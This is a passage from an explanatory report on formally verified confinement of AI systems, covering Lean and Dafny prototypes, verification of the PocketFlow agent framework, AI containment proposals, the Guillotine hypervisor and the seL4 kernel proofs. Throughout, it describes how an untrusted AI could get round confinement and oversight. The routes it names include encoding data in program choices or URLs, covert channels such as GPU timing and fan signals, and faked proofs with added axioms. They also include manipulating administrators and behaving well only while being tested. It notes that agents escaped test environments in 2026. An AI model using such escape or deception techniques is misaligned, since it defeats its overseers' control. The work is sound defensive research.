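The postcondition requires that the tax, in cents, is never negative and never exceeds 20 per cent of the income. The proof works backwards, as Necula's algorithm did, by replacing "tax" in the postcondition with whatever the program last assigned to it. For an income above 10,000, the requirement becomes 0 ≤ (income − 10,000) × 20 ≤ 20 × income. The left half holds because of the test, and the right half holds because subtracting 10,000 makes the product smaller. For any other income, tax is still 0 and the requirement becomes 0 ≤ 20 × income, which follows from the precondition. Without the precondition, the triple would fail because someone with a loss of $5,000 would owe 0 cents, which is more than 20 × −5,000.

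Working backwards produces the weakest precondition. Lean's *Verifying Imperative Programs Using mvcgen*, a tutorial, defines it as a precondition that guarantees the postcondition and that every other sufficient precondition implies. A loop also needs an invariant. The following program adds up the numbers from 1 to n, with the precondition 0 ≤ n and the postcondition 2 × s = n × (n + 1):

```
i := 0; s := 0;
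while i < n do (i := i + 1; s := s + i)
```

A suitable invariant is that i ≤ n and 2 × s = i × (i + 1). It holds at the start, when both variables are 0. Each pass preserves it, because adding i + 1 to s adds 2 × (i + 1) to the left side, and i × (i + 1) + 2 × (i + 1) equals (i + 1) × (i + 2), which is the right side for the next value of i. When the loop ends, i is no longer below n, so i = n and the postcondition follows. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses the same loop to introduce Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes the conditions and the invariant, and the verifier tries to prove the rest.

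A program can satisfy a triple and still be useless. The program "tax := 0" satisfies the tax triple, because the postcondition only sets limits on the tax. A program that loops forever satisfies every triple, because it has no final state to check.

### Dougherty's formal confinement prototype

In 2025 Quinn Dougherty, an engineer who works on formal proofs, built a prototype that puts a language model behind such a check. It works in four steps:

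1. The user writes a precondition and a postcondition in Lean.
2. The AI writes an IMP program.
3. The AI writes a Lean proof that the program satisfies the triple.
4. Lean checks the proof, and the program leaves the box only if the check succeeds.

The user does not have to trust the AI or examine its internal workings. The code is in a public repository belonging to Forall, a small contractor that applies formal methods to AI security.

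Dougherty reported that this setting is so restricted that it meets Lampson's rules "almost for free". That claim is fair for memorylessness and total isolation, but a Hoare triple doesn't cover running time, so masking and enforcement still depend on the supervisor. The rules also apply only to the program that leaves the box. The language model that wrote it runs on ordinary hardware and software, which need their own sandbox.

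A valid proof also leaves the AI some freedom in how it writes the program. If there are twenty places where it can insert or omit a "skip", it can choose among about a million programs that all satisfy the same triple, and so encode 20 bits. Lampson's rules allow this, since the caller is entitled to the output, but the bits reach outsiders if the caller publishes the program. To prevent this, the supervisor can run the program inside the box and release only its result. If the postcondition allows exactly one result for each input, the AI can then choose only whether to answer.

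The check must work even if the proof's supplier is dishonest. Lean's proof language is extensible, so a submitted file can do more than prove the stated theorem. For example, it can add an axiom that assumes the desired conclusion. The tool *SafeVerify* compares the submitted file with the specification and guards against extra axioms, changes to Lean's environment and faults in Lean's proof-finding procedures. Another risk is an error in the kernel, the small program that makes the final check of each proof. A presentation by Lean (2026) lists independent kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean itself. If one kernel accepts a proof and another rejects it, at least one of them has a bug.

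Dougherty says software can fail because the program doesn't match its specification or because the specification doesn't match what people need. A proof rules out only the first kind of failure. He accepts that side channels also remain, and regards formal verification as one of several layers of defence. He renamed his newsletter from "Progress in GSAI" (guaranteed safe AI) to *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025).

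### Verification burden

Dougherty also used the prototype to estimate the verification burden, which is the number of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) used to prove a program correct divided by the number used to write it. The reported burdens were between 1.5 and 4.2, so writing a program and proving it correct took between 2.5 and 5.2 times as many tokens as writing the program alone.

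These figures are weak evidence about larger problems. The abstract gives the range but not the models, tasks or number of runs behind it, so readers cannot tell from it whether 4.2 was typical or came from one hard case. Dougherty later wrote that he had measured the ratio only on problems too small to be meaningful. From experience, he guesses that it varies by a factor of roughly 3 to 10 between problems in one field and 10 to 100 between fields. For comparison, he puts the ratio for the seL4 kernel at about 5, based on 20 person-years of proof and 4 of programming.

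The ratio matters most to whoever has to produce the proof. Research on AI control, which looks for ways to get useful work from an AI that may be working against its overseers, usually assumes that the overseers have much less computation available than the AI. If the overseers had to write the proofs, a ratio of 4.2 would break that assumption. In Dougherty's prototype, the AI writes the proofs and the overseers only run the checker, which takes little computation. The same money then buys less useful work from the AI.

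Verification burden does not include the work of writing the specification, which can be substantial even for simple code. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) notes that a method for evaluating a quadratic function may need more lines of formal conditions than of code. In Dougherty's prototype the user must write these conditions, and an AI that wrote its own could choose ones that are easy to satisfy.

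Finding proofs has become much easier. Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026), in *DafnyPro*, raised the share of correct proofs on a benchmark of Dafny programs to 86 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.5, 16 percentage points more than the model alone. Their tool blocks changes to the program's logic, so the model cannot make the proof easier by altering the program. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes proofs of up to almost ten thousand lines for difficult algorithms. The workflow completed proofs for every algorithm attempted except one, whose unfinished proof had reached 16,658 lines. This work included no controlled comparison with conventional verification, so it gives no figure for the burden either.

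### Proof-carrying code completions

Most programmers who accept code from an AI cannot write a postcondition for it. In *Proof-Carrying Code Completions*, Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024) therefore ask the user only to choose from a list of safety properties written in ordinary language, such as "no file path contains the pattern ..". The user can choose once and reuse the selection for every task.

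The design puts every operation that could do harm into one interface. The prototype, written in Dafny, handles files through an interface of seven methods, including ones to open, read, write and copy them. Each safety property becomes a precondition on these methods, and Dafny must prove that the precondition holds wherever the AI's code calls one. Dafny can check each call separately, even in an unfinished program. If verification fails, the tool sends the error messages back to the model, which may try up to five times.

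Kamran and colleagues tested the prototype on a single task. GPT-4 had to write a function that takes a file name and builds a full path inside the directory /home/user/documents/. When asked for Python without any mention of safety, GPT-4 wrote a function that accepts any name, including names that lead outside the directory. With the prototype, it wrote a Dafny version that passed the verifier on the first attempt. This used about 3,350 tokens and cost about 11 cents.

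GPT-4 wrote four preconditions for the verified function, which require that the file name is not empty, has a valid form and length, and contains no dangerous pattern. The function does not inspect the name when it runs, and the proof shows that the path is safe if the caller meets these conditions. A caller written in Dafny would have to prove that it does, but an ordinary Python program could pass in any name unless someone added a run-time check.

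Preconditions can also contradict one another. No input can then satisfy them all, so the function's body can never run and the verifier accepts anything in it. Kamran and colleagues checked for this by adding a statement that is always false to the body, which the verifier would accept only if the body were unreachable. They also read the code to confirm that it did what the task asked.

The case study shows that the arrangement can work, but it is a poor measure of how much the proof contributed. The Dafny prompt included the safety conditions and five worked examples, while the Python prompt had neither, so GPT-4 might have written safer Python with the same help. The researchers also translated the safety properties into preconditions by hand, and if they had mistranslated one, the proof would have been valid for the wrong property.

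### A proof that covers every action the AI could choose

These prototypes need a new proof for every program the AI writes. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) instead verifies the agent framework, the software that receives an AI's requests and carries them out. The proof still holds if the AI changes, but changing the framework or its rules requires a new one.

They represent the AI in Dafny as a method with no body, declared only to return a value of type Action. This type lists the kinds of request that the framework accepts. Dafny treats the returned value as arbitrary ("havoc" semantics), so the proof has to hold for every possible Action. It therefore covers an AI that is honest, mistaken or hostile, as long as its requests arrive through the framework.

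If the AI asks to read a file, for example, the framework compares the path with the directory the AI may use, then emits either a read event or an event with no effect. The proof that the framework never emits a forbidden read covers these two branches and doesn't depend on why the AI chose the path.

The theorem compares two descriptions of the framework. The abstract model states in simple terms what the framework may do, and the operational model describes in more detail what it does. In both, a step goes from a state s to a state s′ when the AI chooses an action a and the framework emits an event e. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) classifies each step as permitted or forbidden. The theorem has two assumptions:

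- **The abstract model is safe.** Every step it can take satisfies its policy, whatever sequence of actions the AI chooses.
- **The operational model refines it.** The two starting states correspond. From corresponding states, every operational step has a matching abstract step with the same action, a corresponding event and a corresponding next state. If the abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, the operational step satisfies the operational policy.

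Together, the two assumptions imply that every step of the operational model satisfies its policy, for any AI. The proof matches an arbitrary run of the operational model, one step at a time from the corresponding starting states, to a run of the abstract model with exactly the same actions. The first assumption implies that each abstract step is safe, and the second implies that the matching operational step is then safe too. Dafny checked both assumptions for the framework that Moon and Varshney chose.

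The conclusion applies to a real computer only if every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the framework and appears in the model as an event. Dafny does not prove this condition, which is called effect exclusivity.

### Four runs on PocketFlow

The chosen framework is PocketFlow, which its developer describes as minimalist and 100 lines long. It represents an agent's work as a graph. Each node does one job and returns an action that determines the next node. The verified interface has four types of action. The policy lets the agent read files only under a configured workspace directory, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. All three rules are safety properties in Schneider's sense.

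Language models did most of the formal work. A seven-phase automated process used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to explore the code and Claude Opus 4.7 to write the specification, the models and the proof. An AI that writes both a specification and its proof might describe what the code already does and then prove that. Moon and Varshney therefore used what they call an information barrier. They withheld the code while the model derived the safety property, giving it only the interface and a template they trusted.

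Each specification then had to pass three checks before the final proof. The first confirmed that it was well-formed Dafny. The second replaced the important parts of the proof with empty ones, and the verifier had to reject the result, because a specification imposes no requirement if an empty proof satisfies it. The third added a plausible mistake to the proof file, and the verifier had to reject that too.

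They made four runs on two workflows, with and without the barrier. One workflow was an agent that reads files, and the other retrieved documents before answering a question. Every path through both workflows passed the three checks, and Dafny completed every proof. Verifying one path took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds. A whole run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, and the runs without the barrier used 25 to 56 per cent more than those with it. These totals include exploring the code and writing the specification, and there is no matching figure for writing PocketFlow itself, so the verification burden cannot be calculated from them. The work took a lot of tokens for such a small framework, but a user needs to do it only once, not at every request.

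Dafny then translated the verified code into Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the Python version recorded only permitted events. The tests matter because the proof covers the Dafny model, and it applies to the Python version only if Dafny's compiler preserves the model's behaviour. The proof also does not cover a small piece of code that turns the AI's text into one of the four types of action.

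### A safety condition with nothing to check

One of the four runs produced a specification that passed every check without protecting anything. The sensitive operation in the document workflow is reading a document, and the workflow records each read in a list called docs_read. The trusted template had no such list. Its closest equivalent was a list of tool calls, each of which had to be on the approved list.

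With the barrier, the model had no access to the code, so it used the template's vocabulary and recorded each document as if it were a tool call. The resulting condition, though misleadingly named, required every document to be on the approved list. Without the barrier, the model distinguished documents from tool calls and left the list of tool calls empty at every step.

Any statement about every member of an empty list is vacuously true, just as "every phone in this room is switched off" is true of a room without phones. Dafny correctly proved that every recorded tool call was approved, but the proof did not limit which documents the agent could read.

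The second check looked for this sort of emptiness only in the argument linking the two models. That argument was sound. The empty condition was one of the consequences drawn from it, and no check examined those consequences individually. Moon and Varshney propose a further test, that each list mentioned in a safety condition contains something in at least one state the system can reach, but they had not yet built it.

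The barrier gave the better result here, but one workflow is not enough to tell how often that would happen. The barrier was meant to stop a model from copying the code into the specification, and it did not check whether the template suited the task. A person who read only the final theorem would have seen the same reassuring sentence about approved tools in both cases.

### What the guarantee depends on

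Even a nontrivial condition may be weaker than its description. In the published theorem, the file rule requires each recorded path to start with the workspace directory. A path can start there and still lead elsewhere, because the operating system may interpret part of it as a step up to a parent directory. This is the weakness from the case study by Kamran and colleagues. The rule therefore keeps reads inside the workspace only if other code first works out where the path leads.

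Moon and Varshney rank their guarantee, which they call universal, above the empirical guarantee of ordinary sandboxes, which rests on tests. The ranking is right for the events they model, but the two guarantees are harder to separate for a deployed agent, because effect exclusivity may itself depend on a sandbox. If an approved tool can run code that opens network connections directly, only the operating system can block those connections. Moon and Varshney recommend using both kinds of protection. Effect exclusivity is easiest to defend when the AI can only produce text and no approved tool runs code on its behalf.

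The policy also restricts effects more than information. An agent can read a secret file inside its workspace and pass the contents to an approved tool without breaking any of the three rules. A stricter policy could forbid tool calls after such a read, just as Schneider's policy forbids sending messages after a read. The theorem cannot cover noninterference itself, because each policy checks one step at a time. The operational model also leaves out timing, side channels and concurrency, so the supervisor must still handle masking and enforcement.

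The four runs are good evidence that a proof can cover every choice an AI can make when the interface is narrow. They do not show how the effort grows for a framework with dozens of action types, which Moon and Varshney name as the next thing to test. Even a successful proof for a wider interface might not protect much. If the framework permits arbitrary shell commands, which coding agents rely on, it can enforce its policy perfectly while a command does whatever the operating system allows.

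## How a toy setting differs from a working AI system

An AI agent with a shell has a far wider interface than the prototypes, and it may be better at finding leaks than the people who confine it. *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2012) restated Lampson's problem for such an AI. The AI confinement problem is to keep an AI in an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, without the approval of a confinement authority. This authority decides what may pass, as Lampson's customer did.

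Lampson was concerned only with information going out. Yampolskiy's definition also covers information coming in, which matters because an AI that learns how its sandbox works can use that knowledge to escape. A very capable AI also weakens masking and enforcement, since those rules work only for channels that somebody has identified. In Yampolskiy's later essay *The AI containment problem*, an AI sends Morse code by controlling the processor's cooling fan, which few people would think to list as a channel.

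The permitted answers are a problem too. Lampson left them out because the customer is entitled to them and can claim compensation for a wrong one, but compensation doesn't help if an answer persuades its reader to switch off the sandbox. The research institute MIRI points out that an AI's success depends largely on what its programmers believe and want, so it can choose actions for their effect on the programmers' minds. For example, it might make itself look safer during an inspection than it is. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers an AI that can only answer questions, and judges it strictly safer than a general one but still not particularly safe, because people can fall for manipulation or come to depend on it.

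### Assumptions that fail outside the toy setting

The prototypes allow only a few types of action, so one proof can cover every choice the AI might make. *System M* (2015), a logic for reasoning about untrusted code, states the general principle that if every action an interface offers has some property, one can sometimes deduce a useful property of any program confined to that interface, without knowing the program's code. A shell can delete files, copy them and run new programs, so its commands have almost no useful property in common. Total isolation fails if the AI has a shell, and transitivity fails if it has a network, because the remote computer is neither confined nor trusted. To restore both as far as possible, the supervisor can replace the shell with a short list of requests that it carries out itself, and replace the network with local copies of what the AI needs.

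An open-ended task such as "make this website easier to use" has many acceptable outputs, unlike a tax calculation, which has a complete specification. The AI can encode data in its choice among these outputs, as it could with the optional "skip" commands in an IMP program, so masking fails if the customer publishes the result. For example, a program with 256 names, each with two equally good spellings, can carry a 256-bit key. A tool that assigns names and layout by fixed rules would close this channel, but the AI could still encode data in its choice of algorithm. Masking is fully restored only if the specification allows a single output.

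An agent is not memoryless if it keeps notes or carries earlier conversations as context, which it needs to do on long tasks. If it serves two customers, it can then pass the first customer's data to the second, as in Lampson's leak 0. Starting each task from a fresh copy, with separate notes for each customer, prevents this leak. The developer must also keep the transcripts out of later training, since a model can repeat what it was trained on.

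A provider usually runs many copies of a model on shared machines. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) describes how such services keep intermediate results from earlier text in the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computation. If two customers' requests can use the same stored results, the second answer may arrive sooner, and its timing reveals something about the first request. The copies can also signal to one another through the load they create, so enforcement fails. Separate machines would restore enforcement. Fixed shares of time and memory with no common store would too, but unused shares would sit idle, and GPUs are expensive.

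In the prototypes, a proof checker examines the output, but in a working system people often read it and act on it. One can think of the reader as a program that the AI calls by sending text. By Lampson's transitivity rule, the reader must then be confined or trusted, and nobody can confine a person in Lampson's sense. An organisation can instead limit what one reader may do alone, for example by requiring approval from a second person who has not talked to the AI.

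*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) mentions a proposal to allow an AI system only a few yes-or-no questions and to shuffle its answers securely before anyone sees them. Twenty such answers carry at most 20 bits, less than three characters of ordinary text, which is too little to make an argument. But limiting the number of bits does not limit the consequences of an answer, because one bit is enough to say falsely that a reactor design is safe.

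### One coding task under three interfaces

Suppose a company has to update its payroll program for a new tax rule and wants an AI to do the work. The rate is 20 per cent on the part of an income between $10,000 and $50,000, and 40 per cent on the part above $50,000.

Under the narrowest interface, the AI returns an IMP program and a proof. The program takes dollars and gives the tax in cents:

```
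tax := 0;
if 10000 < income then tax := (income + (−10000)) × 20 else skip;
if 50000 < income then tax := tax + (income + (−50000)) × 20 else skip
```

The postcondition states the tax in cents for each range of income in dollars: 0 up to $10,000, 20 × (income − 10,000) from there to $50,000, and 800,000 + 40 × (income − 50,000) above $50,000. An income of $60,000 therefore gives 1,200,000 cents, or $12,000. The postcondition allows exactly one result for each income. If the supervisor runs the program itself and releases only the tax at a fixed time, the company can be sure that the tax is right for every income and that the program affects nothing else. This assumes that the postcondition matches the law and that the proof checker, the interpreter and the hardware work correctly.

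The AI has done very little of the job, though. Whoever wrote the postcondition had already worked out the whole calculation, and a programmer still has to find the old rule in the payroll program, translate the IMP code into that program's language and change the payslips.

Under a wider interface, the AI can read and edit the files in one folder, which contains a copy of the payroll program and its tests, and can run the tests in a sandbox without network access. It can do most of the job, including changes that span several files, but it cannot look up the new rates or install a missing package, so somebody has to supply both beforehand. The supervisor can guarantee that nothing outside the folder changes and that no salary data leaves over the network, if the sandbox and the kernel beneath it have no exploitable flaw. Because the supervisor cannot guarantee that the edits are correct,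 the company can ask for a proof of the tax function but has to rely on tests and review for the rest.

The guarantee about files also ends when somebody runs the edited program outside the sandbox. The program then has whatever permissions the payroll department gave it, perhaps including access to the bank. To keep some protection, the company has to confine the edited program too, giving it only the salary table and a way to submit payments for approval.

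With a shell and internet access, the AI can find the official rates, install packages, test against a copy of the database and submit the finished change, but the supervisor can guarantee much less. It can still protect files outside the sandbox and keep passwords out of it, but it cannot keep salaries secret if the AI can read them and visit any web address. An address with 200 freely chosen characters, each from a set of 64, can carry 1,200 bits. A salary below about a million dollars takes 20 bits, so one request can carry 60 salaries. A list of approved sites makes this harder, but any approved site that accepts text from strangers can pass the data on. The AI can also make changes on other people's computers that the supervisor cannot undo.

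The company can recover some of the lost guarantees by splitting the job. First, the AI collects the rates and packages with internet access but no private data. It then edits the program in a sandbox without a network, using invented salaries for the tests. The company runs the program on real salaries only after review, and never while the AI has a connection. Because the AI never receives the real salaries, it cannot leak them, however clever it is. The split protects correctness less well, because text from the internet can still mislead the AI into making a bad edit.

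### Containment as a tool for testing

In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy propose using containment while testing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. They do not expect containment to keep a very capable AI safe indefinitely. Careful developers will want to test such a system before they use it, but the test itself may be dangerous, because the AI might tamper with the test environment or talk the developers into something rash. The container therefore has to block unintended channels, protect the test from interference and let the developers reset the AI securely.

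Babcock and colleagues concede in their 2017 guidelines that containment "is not a long-term solution for AI safety". In the long run they rely on AI that has learned what people value and helps its developers correct its faults, which would not need a container. But experience with software suggests that developers will not get this right on the first attempt, so they need a container in which to find the mistakes.

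The guidelines also consider cost, which most earlier proposals had ignored. Light containment uses convenient tools such as firewalls and virtual machines. Medium containment may add specialised hardware or prevent the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs, and keeps the cost within the same order of magnitude. Heavy containment is for a superintelligence and includes the shuffled yes-or-no answers. Babcock and colleagues expect that developers in a race would refuse heavy containment because they would fall behind.

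They don't trust any single layer of containment, because a public database of security flaws listed critical flaws from the previous two years in every major virtualization and sandboxing product they looked at. They therefore recommend several dissimilar layers, with tripwires that shut the AI down when they detect something suspicious. They also think disconnecting the machine from the internet is not enough, because an AI could still corrupt the test results or the monitoring, or hide in the hardware.

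MIRI's observation is a problem for this plan, because an AI that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Babcock and colleagues would withhold information about the container and use internal barriers to hide the tripwires from the AI. They considered this practical because researchers control everything that a contained AI learns from. Developers have since given up much of that control by training language models on large amounts of public text, including software manuals and books on persuasion. A coding agent would be of little use without such knowledge. The guidelines also point out that an AI must learn about people to learn their values, and that the same knowledge helps it manipulate them. Containment can still limit the damage during a test, but if an AI may know it is in a container, its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it would behave outside.

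### Hardware built to hold an AI

Guillotine is a proposed hypervisor for AI models that might try to subvert it. On an ordinary processor, the supervisor and the program it confines take turns on the same cores, so each can leave traces in the caches. Mickens and colleagues would put them on separate cores with separate memories, with no wiring through which the model's cores could reach the supervisor's memory. The model would therefore have no shared cache from which to learn what the supervisor is doing.

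The supervisor can pause the model's cores, inspect their memory and clear hidden state inside the processor. Clearing this state supports memorylessness by preventing the model from storing information there and reading it later. To use any device, including a GPU, the model must place a request in a small shared region of memory. The supervisor examines the request and operates the device itself. Each such connection to a device, called a port, is a capability that the supervisor grants.

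Seven administrators control six isolation levels, which range from normal operation to the physical destruction of the data centre. At least five must agree to loosen the isolation, but three are enough to tighten it. An AI that has won over four administrators still cannot loosen anything, and the other three can cut it off. If each administrator independently had a 10 per cent chance of giving in, the AI would win over five or more about once in 5,700 attempts. At 50 per cent, it would succeed 23 per cent of the time. However, the administrators may not be independent, because an argument that persuades one may persuade the others.

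The best argument for Guillotine is that it removes shared hardware from the boundary between model and supervisor, instead of trying to find every leak in hardware designed for speed. Its software can also be simpler than an ordinary hypervisor's, which would make the formal verification that Mickens and colleagues recommend easier. Guillotine does less to prevent leaks through the model's permitted outputs. The design doesn't pad response times, so a model could signal to whoever receives its answers by varying when they arrive.

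The supervisor also has to recognise when a model is misbehaving. Mickens and colleagues list several possible detectors but treat the detector as a black box, even though it belongs to the trusted computing base. Their hardware prevents the model from creating new machine code, but a model with an interpreter for a scripting language could still write new programs as data. Every request to a GPU passes through the supervisor, and the overhead is unknown because the proposal contains no prototype or measurements. They accept that their discussion is speculative because AGI did not exist when they wrote. AI agents escaped from test environments in 2026, so designers now have some real cases to work from.

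### Verified boxes for a transitional period

Dougherty defends a box in which the AI can affect the world only by proving that its code meets a specification set by people. He thinks older advice against boxing AI assumed a different path to superintelligence. He is betting that AI systems will become far better than people at writing proofs before any of them can cause a catastrophe, and that in the interval people could use code from an AI they do not trust. He concedes that an arbitrary superintelligence could probably still escape through side channels.

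He does not propose to prove that the AI is correct. In his view, the best attempt to prove things about neural networks showed that the proofs would require too many resources for models of realistic size. He would also use proofs that need few resources to strengthen ordinary infrastructure, such as the software that protects remote logins and power grids, so that an AI that escaped would have fewer weak systems to attack.

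In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing library, supports verified software but doubts that it can replace work on AI safety. He thinks explicit programs will not outperform machine learning at what it does best, so people will keep using AI directly for those tasks. He also thinks that limiting AI to being a tool is unstable, because a user can ask the tool for the best next action as a series of commands, send them to a robot, and repeat this in a simple loop, which turns the tool into an agent.

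A verified box would stop that loop if the interface did not accept the commands. But many users seem to want a wider interface, judging by the popularity of coding agents with shells, and wider interfaces are harder to cover with proofs. Dougherty claims that nobody can attack a proved program through a mismatch between the program and its specification, but in a footnote he calls this overstated. He says the claim can be defended for pure functions, but that proofs covering effects on the outside world are still far away. The 2026 PocketFlow proof, which covers a few kinds of file read and tool call, makes that look slightly too pessimistic, but proofs are still far from covering a shell.

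### Whether the harms that matter can be specified

Dougherty's footnote cites *Specifications Don't Exist*, an article from Galois, a company that sells formal methods. The article describes a scenario in which aliens will spare humanity if it produces a fully verified version of GCC, a very large compiler, within a year. With unlimited money and warehouses of mathematicians, humanity completes the proof. Enough money can pay for an expensive proof, but money alone can't produce a statement of what people want.

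*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) makes the fullest case that this is where formal guarantees fail, because a proof is about symbols and the harms people fear happen in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, which ruled out certain faults in the code but guaranteed nothing about the landing. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk. Perfect software would therefore only reduce the failure rate to about 40 per cent.

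Dickson considers a proposal for machines that make DNA and come with a proof that they cannot produce anything harmful. He argues that predicting what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the whole body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation is even harder to rule out, because a genuine photograph can mislead out of context. Hatfield-Dodds adds that a formal model of the world only moves the problem, since someone must then show that the model matches reality.

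According to a critical comment published with Dickson's essay, the proposals called for a narrower proof, that a machine cannot make certain listed pathogens, and this does not require simulating a human body. Steve Omohundro, one of the researchers Dickson criticises, suggested a similar rule: the machine makes only sequences that carry a digital signature from a secure government database of safe sequences. One could prove that the machine's software follows this rule. But people would still have to decide which sequences go into the database, and the proof would not show whether they had chosen well.

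Dickson also asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes, with no hidden defect or back door. He concludes that such guarantees would need continuous physical inspection. Guillotine includes physical inspection in its design. The hardware must prove its identity cryptographically before it receives a model and must show whether anyone has tampered with it, and regulators would inspect it in person. Inspection addresses Dickson's objection, but it cannot make the guarantee purely mathematical.

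Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not just practical. Part of the argument is that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. Like the undecidability results, this limits general methods but does not rule out a proof about one restricted interface.

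The two sides often have different harms in mind, so they disagree less than they seem to. Moon and Varshney list sending data out, making irreversible payments, deleting files and tampering with monitoring. A supervisor can recognise and refuse each of these actions without a general definition of harm. The harms Dickson and MIRI describe, misinformation and a manipulated programmer, require only a permitted answer and a person who believes it. The sceptics have the better argument about these harms, because no rule about actions distinguishes good advice from bad. A company would avoid most of them if it let its AI return only a tax figure, but not if it asked the AI whether to trust its new payroll program.

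## Machine-checked proofs of real systems, and the bugs found outside them

A proof about a hundred-line agent framework doesn't show that the method works for software people depend on, but researchers have also produced machine-checked proofs for an operating system kernel, a compiler and several sandboxes. Others have searched such software for bugs and usually found some, but the searches described here found no case where verified code violated the theorem proved about it.

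### What the seL4 proofs cover

seL4 is a microkernel, an operating system kernel reduced to the parts that need full control of the hardware. It provides address spaces, threads, messages between programs, and capabilities similar to those of EROS, which influenced its design. File systems, networking and nearly all device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, reported a proof, checked by Isabelle, that the kernel's C code does exactly what its specification states. They call this functional correctness.

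The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel: an abstract specification of what each system call does, an executable specification of how it does it, and the efficient C code. For example, the abstract specification allows the scheduler to choose any ready thread to run next. In the executable specification, the scheduler searches the threads in order of priority, and the C code does the same using linked lists.

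The team proved that each description refines the one above it, in the same sense as in the PocketFlow proof. The seL4 model lets a program outside the kernel make any change to anything it can access, so the theorem covers malicious programs too. If the assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or loops forever, whatever arguments a program passes to it.

Functional correctness alone does not show that seL4 can confine a program, since a specification could let every program read all of memory. Two later proofs address this gap. In 2011 Sewell and colleagues proved integrity, meaning that a program can change only what its capabilities allow. NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre where the work began, announced a noninterference theorem for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C. The theorem uses a variant called intransitive noninterference, in which a policy can allow information to flow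 from A to B and from B to C, but not directly from A to C. B can then be a trusted filter, such as a firewall.

Confidentiality was harder to prove than integrity because refinement can break noninterference, so the team first had to remove open choices, such as the scheduler's, from the specification. The result protects domains, which are groups of threads that take turns on the processor according to a fixed schedule. The fixed schedule is essentially Van Vleck's way of closing the processor channel, and it leaves the processor idle in the same way.

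For a supervisor that follows Lampson's rules, the integrity theorem limits a program's effects and the confidentiality theorem rules out storage channels inside the kernel. Neither theorem covers timing, so masking and enforcement remain unproved. Work continues on time protection, which aims to close some timing channels.

### Size, effort and the bugs the proof found

The 2009 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed it, counts 7,500 of the C lines as verified and excludes the 1,200 that start the machine. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 3,500 printed pages. By 2026 the proofs had grown to well over a million lines, according to an article by one of the kernel's creators (Heiser 2026, *seL4*).

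Klein and colleagues report that about 9 of the 20 person-years of proof in Dougherty's estimate went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and 11 into seL4 itself. They put the design and writing of the kernel at 2.2 person-years, not 4. Measured in working time, the verification burden was therefore about 9 times the work of designing and writing the kernel, or 5 times without the tools and libraries. They expected a second kernel of this kind to need 6 person-years of proof, which would lower the ratio to about 3.

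Changes to the code also require changes to the proof, and the size of a code change is a poor guide to how much proof work it needs. A new system call that combined existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to verify. Another change affected less than 5 per cent of the code but took about a person-year to verify. It created and deleted capabilities in places where the proof relied on this never happening.

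Heiser adds that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. A specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work, unless engineers could divide the system into largely independent parts. This is a serious obstacle to verifying Linux, which has tens of millions of lines, and it explains why seL4 leaves so much outside the kernel. An AI agent on seL4 still needs some of those services, such as a file system and a network. If two agents share a file system, seL4's proof does not guarantee that the file system won't pass data between them.

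Before verification, student projects and an attempt to move the kernel to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code. Verification uncovered another 144. Most were simple, such as typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure. For example, the interrupt controller signals "no interrupt" with the value 0xFF, but one place in the code tested for a different value. The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of verification, because only a few people had used the kernel by then, but it is still strong evidence that ordinary use misses even obvious faults.

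### What the seL4 proofs assume

Klein and colleagues accept that a proof of this kind shows only that the code has the same bugs as its specification. They argue that the specification is easier to reason about and, when written in the same notation, is a third of the size of the code. They and others then proved integrity and confidentiality, partly to check that the specification was a good one.

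The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the other conditions. The assembly code (about 340 lines on Arm processors) and the code that starts the machine must be correct. The hardware must work as the model predicts, and the kernel must manage the processor's caches and address translation correctly. Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor must be absent or well behaved. The confidentiality proof covers only the information channels in the hardware model. It assumes that the model includes every such channel, which the Foundation says is false.

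The system must also be set up correctly. If two programs that are supposed to be isolated have write access to each other's memory, even a correct kernel will let them use it.

The guarantees also depend on the processor. The table shows the best-verified version of seL4 for each type of processor. It combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with two later or fuller accounts, the Foundation's *seL4 News* and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*.

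| Processor | C code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code matches C code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, 32-bit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arm, 64-bit | Yes | Yes | Yes, since 2026 | No |
| RISC-V, 64-bit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intel and AMD, 64-bit | Yes | No | No | No |

The last column matters because a compiler can introduce errors into correct C code. Where the answer is yes, a separate tool has proved that the compiler's output behaves as the C code should, so users need not trust the compiler. In 2026 the verification company Proofcraft also proved the functional correctness, on RISC-V, of a version of the kernel that can limit each program's processor time.

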